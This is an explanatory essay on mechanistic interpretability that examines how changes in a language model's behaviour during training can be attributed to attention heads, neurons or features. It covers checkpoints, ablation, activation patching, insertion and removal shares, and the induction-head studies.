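# Validating attributions of behaviour change during training to components inside a neural network

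## Checkpoints, components and interventions

A neural network's behaviour changes during training. A language model may learn to complete a kind of sentence it previously could not, or a chat model may stop producing insults after further training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what networks do by examining their internal computations, often attribute such changes to a particular component inside the network. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, for example, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) observed one type of component forming during or just before the emergence of a new skill, and concluded that the component was responsible for the skill. The practical question is when to believe such a claim.

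### Parts of a language model

A network's parameters are the millions or billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Training changes only the parameters, so if two versions of a model have different activations on the same sentence, the difference comes from their parameters.

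Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a score for every token that could come next. At each token position it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it:

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after the attention part of the layer has added its output. The formula leaves out some rescaling steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) unrolls the formula to show that the final stream is the input plus the sum of everything the layers added. This is why it makes sense to talk about one component's contribution and to remove it.

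The attention part of a layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head moves information between words by giving every earlier position a weight and copying information from the heavily weighted ones. The feed-forward part, usually called the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), works on each position separately. Its units are neurons. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a neuron as a pair of weight vectors, one that detects a pattern in the stream and one that the neuron adds back when the pattern is there.

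Many neurons respond strongly to several unrelated things, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation, so researchers also work with features. A feature is a direction in a model's activations that represents a recognisable property of the input or of the model's state. The further the activations extend along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Barez and colleagues use the word more broadly, to include curved structures as well as directions. They also caution that finding one direction that controls, say, whether a model refuses a request does not mean that the model represents refusal only there.

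The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite a frozen model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Crosscoders extend this method to two or more models with one shared dictionary. Here, "component" means a head, a neuron, a layer, a feature, or a set of them.

### Training and checkpoints

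Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining, by far the largest, adjusts the parameters so that the model predicts the next token in a huge body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Preference training uses pairs of answers, with one in each pair marked as better. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), increases the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measured against the starting model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring procedure rewards them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable.

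Every stage adjusts the parameters in many small steps, and in ordinary training no step assigns a function to a particular head or neuron. Researchers have to find out afterwards which component does what.

Attributing a change in behaviour during training to a component requires checkpoints. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's parameters at one moment of training, and the models before and after fine-tuning also count as checkpoints. For a long time, researchers had few to study. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) counted one public checkpoint for each GPT-2 model, two for OPT and eight for BLOOM, all widely used language models. Their own suite, trained at the non-profit EleutherAI so that others could study training, has 154 per model.

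Pythia consists of 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. At each size, one model was trained on a public collection of English text and the other on a copy without near-duplicates. Checkpoints are available from the start of training, after 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step uses about 2.1 million tokens, and a full run uses about 300 billion. All models received their data in the same order, so a researcher can look up exactly which text came between one checkpoint and the next. But after step 1,000, neighbouring checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart, and a researcher cannot tell which of two events within that gap came first.

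One training run is also only one sample. Rivière and Trott (2025) note in *Start Making Sense(s)* that Pythia models exist in nine further versions with different random seeds (the seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices). They used these extra runs to test whether what they saw in one model recurred in the others.

### One sentence, three interventions

The standard small example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. The model is given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification. The plausible wrong answer is "John".

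To score a model on this, take its logits, the raw scores it gives to candidate tokens before it converts them into probabilities. The logit difference is

$$\mathrm{LD} = \mathrm{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{John})$$

A positive value means the model gives Mary a higher probability than John. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the logits, so a logit difference of $d$ makes Mary $e^d$ times as probable as John. GPT-2 small has an average logit difference of 3.56 over 100,000 such prompts, which corresponds to a ratio of about 35 to one.

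A behaviour measure is the number used to score a behaviour at a checkpoint, and logit difference is one example. The choice of measure can make the same model look nearly perfect or rather mediocre. Wang and colleagues found that, on the same prompts, GPT-2 small rates the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time but gives the right name an average probability of only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which ran the task again on its own prompts, reports an accuracy of 79.7%. Anyone who wants to say how much a behaviour changed during training therefore has to choose a measure first and keep to it.

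GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" in roughly three steps. Some attention heads detect that "John" has occurred twice, others pass this information to the end of the sentence, and a last group, the name mover heads, attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Together with some supporting groups, these make up 26 heads. They form a circuit, which is a set of components and the connections between them that together carry out a task. The evidence for this circuit comes from two kinds of intervention.

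Ablation removes a component's contribution. Setting the component's output to zero is a crude way to do this, because zero is an arbitrary value and later layers may rely on the component's average output. Wang and colleagues got noisy results from zeroing, so they replaced the output with its average over prompts that had the same grammar but three unrelated names. An average over ordinary task prompts would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, because this is true of all those prompts, and the circuit depends on that information.

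Ablation can also mislead, because a small effect does not show that a component was unused. When the team removed all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because eight other heads, which they call backup name movers, had taken over the copying. The team guesses that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had made the model robust to losing components.

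Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with the activation from another run and measures the effect on behaviour. It needs a second prompt that differs in the one respect of interest. Tigges and colleagues use sentences in which Mary does the giving ("…, Mary gave a drink to"), so that the right answer flips to John. Run the model on this corrupted prompt and store the output of one head. Then run it on the original prompt, overwrite that head's output with the stored one, and let everything downstream compute as usual. The effect of the head is

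$$\mathrm{LD}(\text{original run}) - \mathrm{LD}(\text{original run with the head's output replaced})$$

A large positive effect means that the head carried information about which name to choose. A head whose output is the same for both prompts scores zero, however active it is, so patching is more selective than ablation. A refinement called path patching replaces the activation only along chosen routes through the network. Using it, Wang's team found three heads that act directly on the output to favour the right name and two that act directly against it.

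They then tested the whole circuit by ablating every attention head outside it. The remaining heads kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. A harsher test removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, then compares the two. A search for unfavourable sets of heads found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. So even this unusually careful account leaves out components that can contribute to the model's behaviour.

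Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs. For the store sentence, one could average the residual stream at the last word over many prompts whose answer is Mary, subtract the average over prompts whose answer is John, and add a multiple of the result while the model processes a new sentence. (This is only an illustration; Wang's team did not do it.) If the logit difference rises, the direction has causal influence on the answer. But Barez and colleagues warn that the added vector may shift several features at once, or reach the output by a route that the model does not normally use. A rise therefore does not show that the model relies on this direction when it runs without steering.

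### Causal about the model, silent about its training

Correlational evidence shows that internals and behaviour vary together, while causal evidence comes from changing the internals and measuring the behaviour. The work on GPT-2 small has both. The name mover heads put an average of 0.59 of their attention on the right name, and the more they attended to a name, the more strongly their output favoured it, with a correlation above 0.81. These correlational results would look the same if later layers cancelled the heads' output. Patching the heads reduced the logit difference, which rules that out.

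But the test rules this out for only one set of parameters. Suppose the name mover heads of GPT-2 small had passed every possible test on the finished model. At least three histories would fit the result. The heads may have formed and thereby given the model its skill. The model may already have had the skill through other heads, with the name movers taking over later, which is plausible given the backup heads. Or some earlier change may have produced both the skill and the heads. All three histories end in the same finished model, so no ablation of that model can distinguish them. Barez and colleagues argue that removing a component from the final model shows that it is necessary for the behaviour at that checkpoint, but not that its formation caused the behaviour to develop. OpenAI released only one checkpoint of GPT-2 small, so nobody outside the company can examine earlier ones.

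Most circuit analysis provides causal evidence, often well controlled, but only about a finished model. Causal evidence about a change during training requires an intervention across time, such as altering the training run itself or copying a component's weights from one checkpoint into another (a parameter transplant).

### The case for studying training

Researchers disagree about whether that is worth the trouble. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that it is, and that the field has its priorities wrong. Stella Biderman also led the Pythia project. They criticise the habit of treating a model as a fixed object and patching its faults. When the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI quietly appended words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which changed the pictures but left the bias in the model. They think a scientific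 account would explain why training produced the behaviour, and would then apply to any model that such training produces.

They propose three signs of progress, from easiest to hardest: predicting a property of a model before the training run ends, redirecting a run that is going wrong, and designing a procedure that reliably produces a desired property. The first already works for a model's overall prediction error, which developers forecast from model size and computing budget. None of the three proves understanding, as they concede, since one could fit a curve or search through training recipes without knowing why anything works.

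Two of their points bear directly on attribution. The first concerns the level of description, since a statement about a specific component, such as the position paper's example of "neuron 347 in layer 8", may be true of one model without describing what training tends to produce. Rivière and Trott found that the layers containing the heads most responsible for distinguishing word senses differ between random seeds. The second is a case in which training history overturned an interpretation. Some neurons in image classifiers respond to only one class of object, and inspecting finished networks made them seem like natural units of explanation. Later work showed that these neurons hurt performance, and then that they were left over from an early phase of training.

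The paper answers four opposing views. Some people think engineering is enough because systems keep improving without theory. The paper replies that the improvements are real but local, since they do not let anyone anticipate failures, and success at one scale gives little guidance at the next. Others think networks are too complex, or training too random, for theory. In response, the paper points to the forecasts of prediction error, and to thermodynamics and genetics, which handle random processes statistically. This is probably its best reply, since the forecasts exist. Still others would hand research over to AI systems and not insist that humans understand the results. The paper replies that a research process nobody can follow yields faster iteration on models whose failures remain obscure. This is fair, but it will not persuade someone who only wants the better model.

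The fourth and most pressing view, often voiced by people who work on safety, is that systems are going into use now and harm has to be reduced with the tools at hand. Biderman and colleagues accept the need for stopgaps, but claim that recurring failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) are a direct result of the habit of patching. The paper supports this causal claim about training with examples of jailbreaks, but doesn't compare patched models with models built some other way. Comparisons of roughly that kind are starting to appear. Barez and colleagues describe work in which O'Brien and colleagues trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering could remove knowledge used as a proxy for knowledge of dangerous biology. Such experiments are expensive, and few groups can run them. Even without running them,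 a pragmatist who applies preference training to a finished model and then reports which neurons it turned down has made a claim about what training did, and needs to provide evidence for it.

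## What it means to attribute a change in behaviour to a component

Suppose a language model gets better at indirect object identification between steps 5,000 and 50,000 of its training, and a researcher writes that a group of attention heads is responsible. She may mean that the later model uses these heads, that the change in the heads accounts for some or all of the improvement, or that the model improved because the heads formed. Any one of these can be true while another is false, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others. In *Explaining Behavioral Shifts in Large Language Models Requires a Comparative Approach*, Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026) reviewed work that compares checkpoints and found limited agreement on which claims each type of evidence warrants.

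### Three claims and their counterfactuals

The support claim is that a component contributes to a behaviour at one checkpoint. Its truth depends on that checkpoint alone: if someone removed the component, the behaviour would weaken. With $B$ for the behaviour measure and $X$ for the component, the relevant quantity is

$$B(\text{checkpoint}) - B(\text{checkpoint without } X)$$

This is what Wang and colleagues measured when they ablated heads in GPT-2 small.

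The difference claim is that a change in a component accounts for a stated share of the behavioural difference between two checkpoints. Its counterfactual is a hybrid model, made by putting the later version of the component into the earlier model or the earlier version into the later model. The claim concerns how far this swap alone moves the behaviour from one checkpoint's level towards the other's.

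The developmental claim is that the formation of a component during training caused the behaviour to appear. Here the counterfactual is a whole training run, with the same data in the same order and the same seed, except that something keeps $X$ from forming. The claim is true if the behaviour then appears later, more weakly or not at all. At any given training step, the quantity is

$$B(\text{actual run}) - B(\text{run in which } X \text{ never forms})$$

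None of the three labels is an established term; they serve here to keep apart what a phrase like "responsible for" can run together.

A component can support a behaviour at both checkpoints and explain none of the difference between them. For example, a chat model may need the attention heads that copy words from the prompt in order to insult a user by name, both before and after preference training. Removing these heads would then lower the toxicity score at either checkpoint, but if training did not change them, they explain none of the fall in toxicity. Budhathoki, Michailidis and Janzing (2022), in *Explaining the root causes of unit-level changes*, made it an axiom that any method for attributing a change must assign zero to a cause that did not change. In their example, education affects wages, but if someone's wage changes between two years and her education does not, education contributed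 nothing to the change.

A component can also be responsible for a change in behaviour without supporting that behaviour in the later model. For example, a head might push the early model towards the wrong name until training silences it, which raises accuracy. Ablating the head in the later model would then have no effect, but restoring its early version would undo the improvement. A researcher who looks for the source of the change only among the components that the later model uses will miss this head.

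The difference claim and the developmental claim can be true of different components when one mechanism replaces another, as the name movers of GPT-2 small may have replaced an earlier one. Suppose a skill first appears at step 10,000 through one group of heads, and a second group takes over by step 50,000 while the first fades. A comparison of step 5,000 with step 50,000 will show that the second group accounts for the whole difference, but the developmental claim is true of the first group.

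*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosophy of causation in which Suzy's rock shatters a bottle just before Billy's rock would have done so. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's throw. Training may work similarly. Suppose a researcher blocks the heads that first learn a skill, and other heads learn it 500 steps later. The formation of the first heads then made almost no difference to whether the model acquired the skill, although it does explain how and when the model acquired it in the actual run. A developmental claim should therefore specify whether it is about if the behaviour appears, when it appears, or which components it appears through.

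Which training data produced the component is a separate question, and Barez and colleagues survey training-data attribution apart from the attribution of transitions to components. The counterfactual for training-data attribution is a run without certain examples. Counterfactual dependence does not always pass along a chain, so even if certain documents produced the heads and the heads produced the skill, it does not follow that the documents produced the skill. In another of Mueller's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. He ducked because of the boulder and survived because he ducked, but he did not survive because of the boulder, since he would also have survived without it. Similarly, a model trained without the documents might have learned the skill in some other way.

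### Insertion share and removal share

Of the three claims, only the difference claim has a number in it. Write $B(\text{early})$ and $B(\text{late})$ for the behaviour measure at the two checkpoints and let $D = B(\text{late}) - B(\text{early})$ be the total change. There are two ways to work out how much of $D$ belongs to a component $X$, depending on which model receives the foreign part:

$$\text{insertion share} = \frac{B(\text{early with late } X) - B(\text{early})}{D}$$

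$$\text{removal share} = \frac{B(\text{late}) - B(\text{late with early } X)}{D}$$

The insertion and removal shares can differ and both be correct. Suppose accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, so $D$ is 40 points. Giving the early model the late version of $X$ raises accuracy to 60%, an insertion share of 10/40, or 25%. Giving the late model the early version of $X$ lowers accuracy to 62%, a removal share of 28/40, or 70%.

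Activation patching between two prompts uses the same two operations under different names. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run, like insertion, and noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run, like removal. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, pairs noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency. This is a useful way to remember them, provided that necessity and sufficiency are understood as relative to everything else in the receiving model.

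The two shares differ because they test the component in different company. Insertion tests the late $X$ among early parts, and removal tests it among late ones. When a researcher exchanges parameters, the late model with the early $X$ is the very same hybrid as the early model with the late version of everything else. It follows that

$$\text{removal share of } X = 1 - \text{insertion share of everything else that changed}$$

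In the example above, the rest of the training has an insertion share of 30%. A removal share of 70% for $X$ means that the rest of the training gets the model 30% of the way without $X$, but $X$ alone would not necessarily get it 70% of the way.

The first choice to make before applying either formula is whether the change is large enough to divide among components. Ciaperoni and colleagues count a change as a behavioural shift only when it exceeds a threshold set for the application. In their invented example, successive versions of a medical assistant recommend urgent care in 80%, 90% and 20% of emergencies. With a threshold of 50 points, only the drop from 90% to 20% counts. Calculating shares also requires a rule of this kind, because $D$ is the denominator and a small $D$ turns measurement noise into large percentages.

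The researcher also has to choose whether "the late $X$" means the component's weights or its activations at the later checkpoint. A head can keep the same weights and still produce a different output at that checkpoint because the layers below it have changed. Its share of the change in behaviour is then zero if she moves weights, but may be large if she moves activations.

### Three toy cases

Suppose that $B$ goes from 0 to 1 and that only two components, $X$ and $Y$, changed.

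In one case the behaviour needs both $X$ and $Y$. For example, $X$ might detect that a name occurs twice, and $Y$ might use this information to copy the other name. The early model still scores 0 when only $X$ is replaced with its late version, so the insertion share of $X$ is 0. The late model also scores 0 when $X$ is replaced with its early version, so the removal share of $X$ is 1. $Y$ has the same two shares.

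In another, either component is enough on its own, as when $X$ and $Y$ are both copying heads. Inserting the late $X$ raises the early model's score to 1, so the insertion share is 1. Returning $X$ to its early state does not lower the late model's score, because $Y$ still produces the behaviour, so the removal share is 0.

The contributions of the components may also add up. If $X$ contributes 0.4 and $Y$ contributes 0.6, each regardless of the other, both shares of $X$ are 0.4 and both shares of $Y$ are 0.6. The table shows the case in which they contribute equally, and its last column is the average of the two shares.

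| | $B$ with neither late | only $X$ late | only $Y$ late | both late | insertion share of $X$ | removal share of $X$ | average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Either sufficient | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the same pattern for patching between prompts. When two components feed an AND gate, noising finds both and denoising finds neither. When they feed an OR gate, denoising finds both and noising finds neither. A researcher who runs only one of the tests will therefore miss the components that only the other can find.

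The removal shares sum to 200% in the first row and 0% in the second. Shares measured in one direction therefore need not sum to 100%, so a removal share of 40% does not imply that the remaining 60% lies elsewhere.

Which of the three cases applies can also depend on the behaviour measure. Suppose $X$ and $Y$ each always add 2 to the logit difference. If a prompt starts at −3, one component brings it to −1 and both bring it to +1. The components are additive in logit difference, and each has a share of one half. But the model answers correctly only with both components, so both look necessary when the measure is accuracy. If the prompt starts at −1, either component alone is enough to make the answer correct, so they look redundant by accuracy.

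### Averaging the two directions

When the insertion and removal shares of $X$ conflict, the obvious response is to average them. For two components, this average is the Shapley value, which cooperative game theory uses to divide a group's winnings among its players. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) explains the general method. Players are added one at a time, each is credited with the gain when it joins, and each player's credits are averaged over all possible orders. Two components have only two possible orders, and $X$ is credited with its insertion share if it is added first and its removal share if it is added second.

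There is a good case for averaging over all orders of replacement. Budhathoki and colleagues, who use Shapley values to divide a change between changed inputs and a changed mechanism, point out that any single order is arbitrary and that each order yields a different answer. Averaging removes the arbitrariness. The Shapley value is also the only rule that satisfies four plausible conditions: credits sum to the total change, interchangeable players get equal credit, a player that never changes anything gets none, and credits add when two games are added together.

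In the last column of the table, $X$ and $Y$ each get one half in every row because they are interchangeable, whether the behaviour collapses without $X$ or doesn't suffer at all. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) gives a formula for this in the case of two attributes, where each one's Shapley value is its unique contribution plus half of their redundancy and half of their synergy. Somebody deciding which component to remove from a model would want to know whether the two are redundant or synergistic, which the Shapley value alone doesn't show.

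Dhamdhere and colleagues propose to report the joint effect separately. For two components, their index consists of the insertion share of each and a term for the pair:

$$\text{interaction} = \frac{B(\text{both late}) - B(\text{only } X \text{ late}) - B(\text{only } Y \text{ late}) + B(\text{neither late})}{D}$$

This is +1 when both components are necessary, −1 when either alone suffices and 0 when their effects add. It equals the removal share of $X$ minus its insertion share, so a researcher who has measured both shares can calculate it from them.

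Another way to avoid averaging is to fix one order, and for a change during training the natural choice is the order in which the components changed. If $X$ changed before $Y$ and the behaviour needs both changes, this order gives all the credit to $Y$, because the behaviour did not change until $Y$ did. If either change is enough, $X$ gets all the credit. Historical order may be what a developmental claim is about, but it is a poor measure of how much the late model depends on each component. Components also usually change together over thousands of steps, which leaves no clear order to use.

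The claim that component $X$ explains 40% of the change is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the 40% is an insertion share, a removal share, or an average of the two. An average can hide very different results. If the insertion share is 10% and the removal share is 70%, $X$ produces little of the change by itself, but the late model depends on it heavily. If the two shares are swapped, the average is still 40%, but $X$ produces most of the change by itself and the late model depends on it very little.

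### Interaction effects in a real model

In real networks, the two directions can give very different results, according to *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026). The paper shows that denoising measures the effect that passes through the component alone, while noising measures this effect plus an interaction term, which reflects how much the component's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model. Researchers usually rank components by noising, so their rankings mix the component's own effect with the interaction. The paper compared prompts within one model, not checkpoints, so its numbers are not shares of a training change, but the same algebra applies.

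Their main test case is the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, with 1,000 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the corrupted prompt has the same template but three unrelated names. Inserting the clean output of one name mover head, head 9 in layer 9, into the corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, the largest increase for any of the model's 144 heads. Removing it from the clean run lowers the logit difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest decrease. The interaction term is the removal effect minus the insertion effect, or −2.281. Another name mover head ranks second by insertion but 142nd by removal, because removing it slightly raises the logit difference.

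Other heads show the opposite pattern. An induction head in layer 5, which helps detect the repeated name, ranks second by removal, but inserting it adds only 0.02 because its contribution depends on other heads being active at the same time. Neither list of single heads therefore recovers the circuit, since ranking by removal moves the most powerful name mover down the list and ranking by insertion leaves out nearly all the heads that detect the repetition.

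A negative interaction sometimes indicates a backup, as in the toy case where either component suffices. Removing one backup head had an effect of 0.05 with the name movers intact and 0.31 once the researchers had ablated them. But three other heads with negative interaction terms had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. A single head's term shows that its effect depends on something else in the model, but doesn't identify what that is. Mueller cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet shown fully redundant causes acting simultaneously in a large language model, and that causes in networks usually each add at least a little. The toy case, with a removal share of exactly 0, is probably best treated as a limit that real components approach to varying degrees.

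How large should one expect the interaction to be? Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive an expression for it:

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_X^{\top}\, \bar{H}\, \delta_{\text{rest}}$$

Here $\delta_X$ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_{\text{rest}}$ is the change in whatever reaches the later layers by other routes, and $\bar{H}$ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the behaviour measure between the two prompts. If the later layers respond linearly, or if either change is zero, there is no interaction. Very similar prompts should therefore give similar rankings in both directions. They do in a subject-verb agreement task where one word switches between singular and plural, with a rank correlation of 0.996 in GPT-2 small. With three unrelated names in the store sentence, the correlation is 0.509 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in the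 larger GPT-2 medium.

The argument requires little more than a smooth behaviour measure, so a similar argument should hold for two sets of parameters. Insertion and removal shares would then be nearly equal between neighbouring checkpoints, but could differ between a base model and a heavily fine-tuned one. This is an extrapolation, since the paper contains no test across checkpoints. It suggests that reporting only one of the two shares is riskiest for the large changes that people most want to explain.

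### If the change is spread over the whole network

One possible objection to attribution is that no single component causes a new behaviour. A network can represent a concept across many units, with no single unit standing for it, an idea Barez and colleagues trace back to 1986. Components also develop in response to one another during training. On this view, their contributions cannot be separated, so it makes no sense to attribute a percentage of the change to one head.

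The objection is right about "the" cause, but shares do not require a single cause. In both formulas, $X$ can be a set of components, and the measurement then includes any interaction among them. If the behaviour needs both $X$ and $Y$, each has an insertion share of 0, while the pair has an insertion share of 1 and a removal share of 1. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes this approach with attention heads, scoring a set by patching all of its heads jointly, in both directions.

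The share of a set of components has to be measured jointly, because the sum of its members' individual shares can be very different. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small with those from the corrupted prompt, the logit difference fell by 3.68. When they replaced only the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit, it fell by 4.75. The other heads help the model while the circuit is working but push towards the wrong name when it isn't, so replacing their outputs too made the drop smaller.

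Finding the right set is harder. 144 heads can be combined into about $2 \times 10^{43}$ possible sets, and interaction effects make the usual shortcut of ranking heads one at a time less reliable. Testing pairs helps only partly. Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, built an artificial network with known redundant and complementary parts and used interventions on single units and pairs to learn its structure. The method recovered the redundant parts well, but not reliably the complementary ones.

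The set also has to be small for its share to be informative, since the set of everything that changed has a share of 100% in both directions by definition. If a few heads reach high shares in both directions, the change is local enough to attribute to them, however distributed the rest of the network is. If the shares instead rise evenly with every head added, the objection holds for that behaviour, and the difference claim is true of a layer or the whole model rather than of any head.

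## Evidence from timing: components that appear when a behaviour appears

Before a researcher can give a component a share of a change, she needs candidates, and the cheapest way to find them is to compare dates. With saved checkpoints, she can score the behaviour and every attention head at each one, then look for heads that changed when the behaviour did. She doesn't have to intervene in the model or train anything. The inference usually runs like this:

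1. The component forms between two checkpoints.
2. The behaviour improves between the same two checkpoints.
3. Therefore the component produces the behaviour.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, because training changes much else between the same two checkpoints. Barez and colleagues report that several kinds of attention head, including some that track syntax, can take on their functions during the same window of training. The component and the behaviour may also have a common cause, if training first gives the network some general ability that both need.

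Coarse checkpoints make accidental matches likely. Suppose a behaviour jumps in one of the 14 gaps between 15 checkpoints. If each of a model's 144 heads also changed suddenly once, at random and independently of the behaviour, about ten would change in that same gap. Real changes tend to cluster early in training, which makes accidental matches even more common. A head that changed in the same gap as the behaviour may also have changed after it, in which case the head cannot have caused the jump.

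The way a behaviour is measured can make gradual improvement look like a sudden jump. Suppose a task needs ten correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, so it completes the task with probability $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the success rate rises from 0.1% to only 11%, but a further rise to 0.99 takes it to 90%. A researcher who looks for a sudden change inside the network may then attribute the jump to a component that happened to change at that time. According to Barez and colleagues, such measures explain some reports of abilities emerging abruptly, but not all, since other researchers have found sharp transitions in continuous measures too.

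A real jump in behaviour can occur without a matching jump in any component. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Singh and others in which many heads developed gradually and their contributions largely added up. The abrupt improvement came from the total, so a search for one head that changed abruptly would have found nothing.

### Induction heads and in-context learning

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic made the best-known timing argument in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). They wanted to explain in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, so they followed 34 transformers through training.

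An induction head continues a pattern that has occurred before. Suppose a story contains "Mrs Dursley" and the model has just read "Mrs" again. In an earlier layer, one attention head has copied information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. In a later layer, the induction head uses this information to attend from the second "Mrs" to "Dursley" and raises the logit of "Dursley". To find such heads, the team gave each model a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. They looked for heads that attended to the token that had followed the current one the first time and made that token more probable. Because the tokens were random, the models could not predict the repeat from phrases memorised in training.

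They measured in-context learning by comparing predictions late and early in a text:

$$\text{in-context learning score} = \text{loss at token 500} - \text{loss at token 50}$$

Loss here is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual token, measured in nats. The score is negative when context helps, but researchers usually report its absolute value. An absolute value of 0.4 nats means the model typically assigns the actual token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

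In models with more than one layer, the size of the score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed abruptly in the same window, and the loss curve showed a bump. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning, which is expected if the mechanism needs two layers of attention.

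The team also checked what the models had learned in the window, using the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the window, the models were much better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which had occurred earlier in the text. They were worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head would produce this error. This is probably better evidence than the shared timing, because many causes could improve predictions at that time, but few would make this one worse.

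More than 75% of final in-context learning formed in the window. That figure includes the effects of everything that changed during that period of training, so it does not measure the share of in-context learning that inserting induction heads would produce or removing them would eliminate. Olsson and colleagues remark that one might naively credit all of it to the heads.

They acknowledged that they had "merely shown that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning", and they had only 15 points in time for their large models. As a possible common cause, they suggested that the models might have learned in this window to combine layers through the residual stream, which would make induction heads and many other mechanisms possible. They also warned that a constant score does not imply a constant mechanism. Loss at token 50 keeps falling during training, so the same gain of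 0.4 nats starts from a lower baseline and may need additional mechanisms. They therefore considered the case for induction heads stronger at the transition than at the end of training.

Timing was only part of the team's evidence. Ablating induction heads in small models without MLPs removed almost all in-context learning, and an architectural change that made the heads easier to form shifted the window. But the team had no ablations for its full-scale models, and it rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning in those models as correlational.

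### When the dates agree and the mechanism differs

A model's score can stay steady while its mechanism changes, at least in a small artificial setting. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. Three of the eight were of the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy the label from context. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could instead memorise the labels in its weights. To tell these strategies apart, the researchers tested the models on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, where only copying works, and on sequences without a matching character, where only memory works.

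The models first learned to copy labels from context, then slowly shifted to using labels they had memorised. This switch wasn't visible in their accuracy on ordinary training sequences, which was 100%, or in their training loss, which kept falling. Earlier researchers using the same settings stopped training after 500,000 steps and missed the switch, whereas Singh and colleagues trained for up to 50 million steps. They used two seeds per experiment and didn't test large language models. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent the copying from fading. The result shows that the strategy a network uses when a behaviour appears may not be the one it ends up with, but it doesn't show that induction heads stopped working, because Singh and colleagues didn't track them.

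For language models, the strongest challenge concerns few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model answers a new case correctly after seeing several worked examples of a task, such as countries paired with their capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified attention heads whose output represents the task itself. Researchers find these function-vector heads by averaging a head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserting this average into a prompt with shuffled example answers, and measuring how much the probability of the right answer recovers. Some of the heads with large effects did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

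Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score did not overlap. But induction heads still tended to have fairly high function-vector scores, so ablating them also removed part of the function-vector mechanism. In models above 1 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still caused a large drop.

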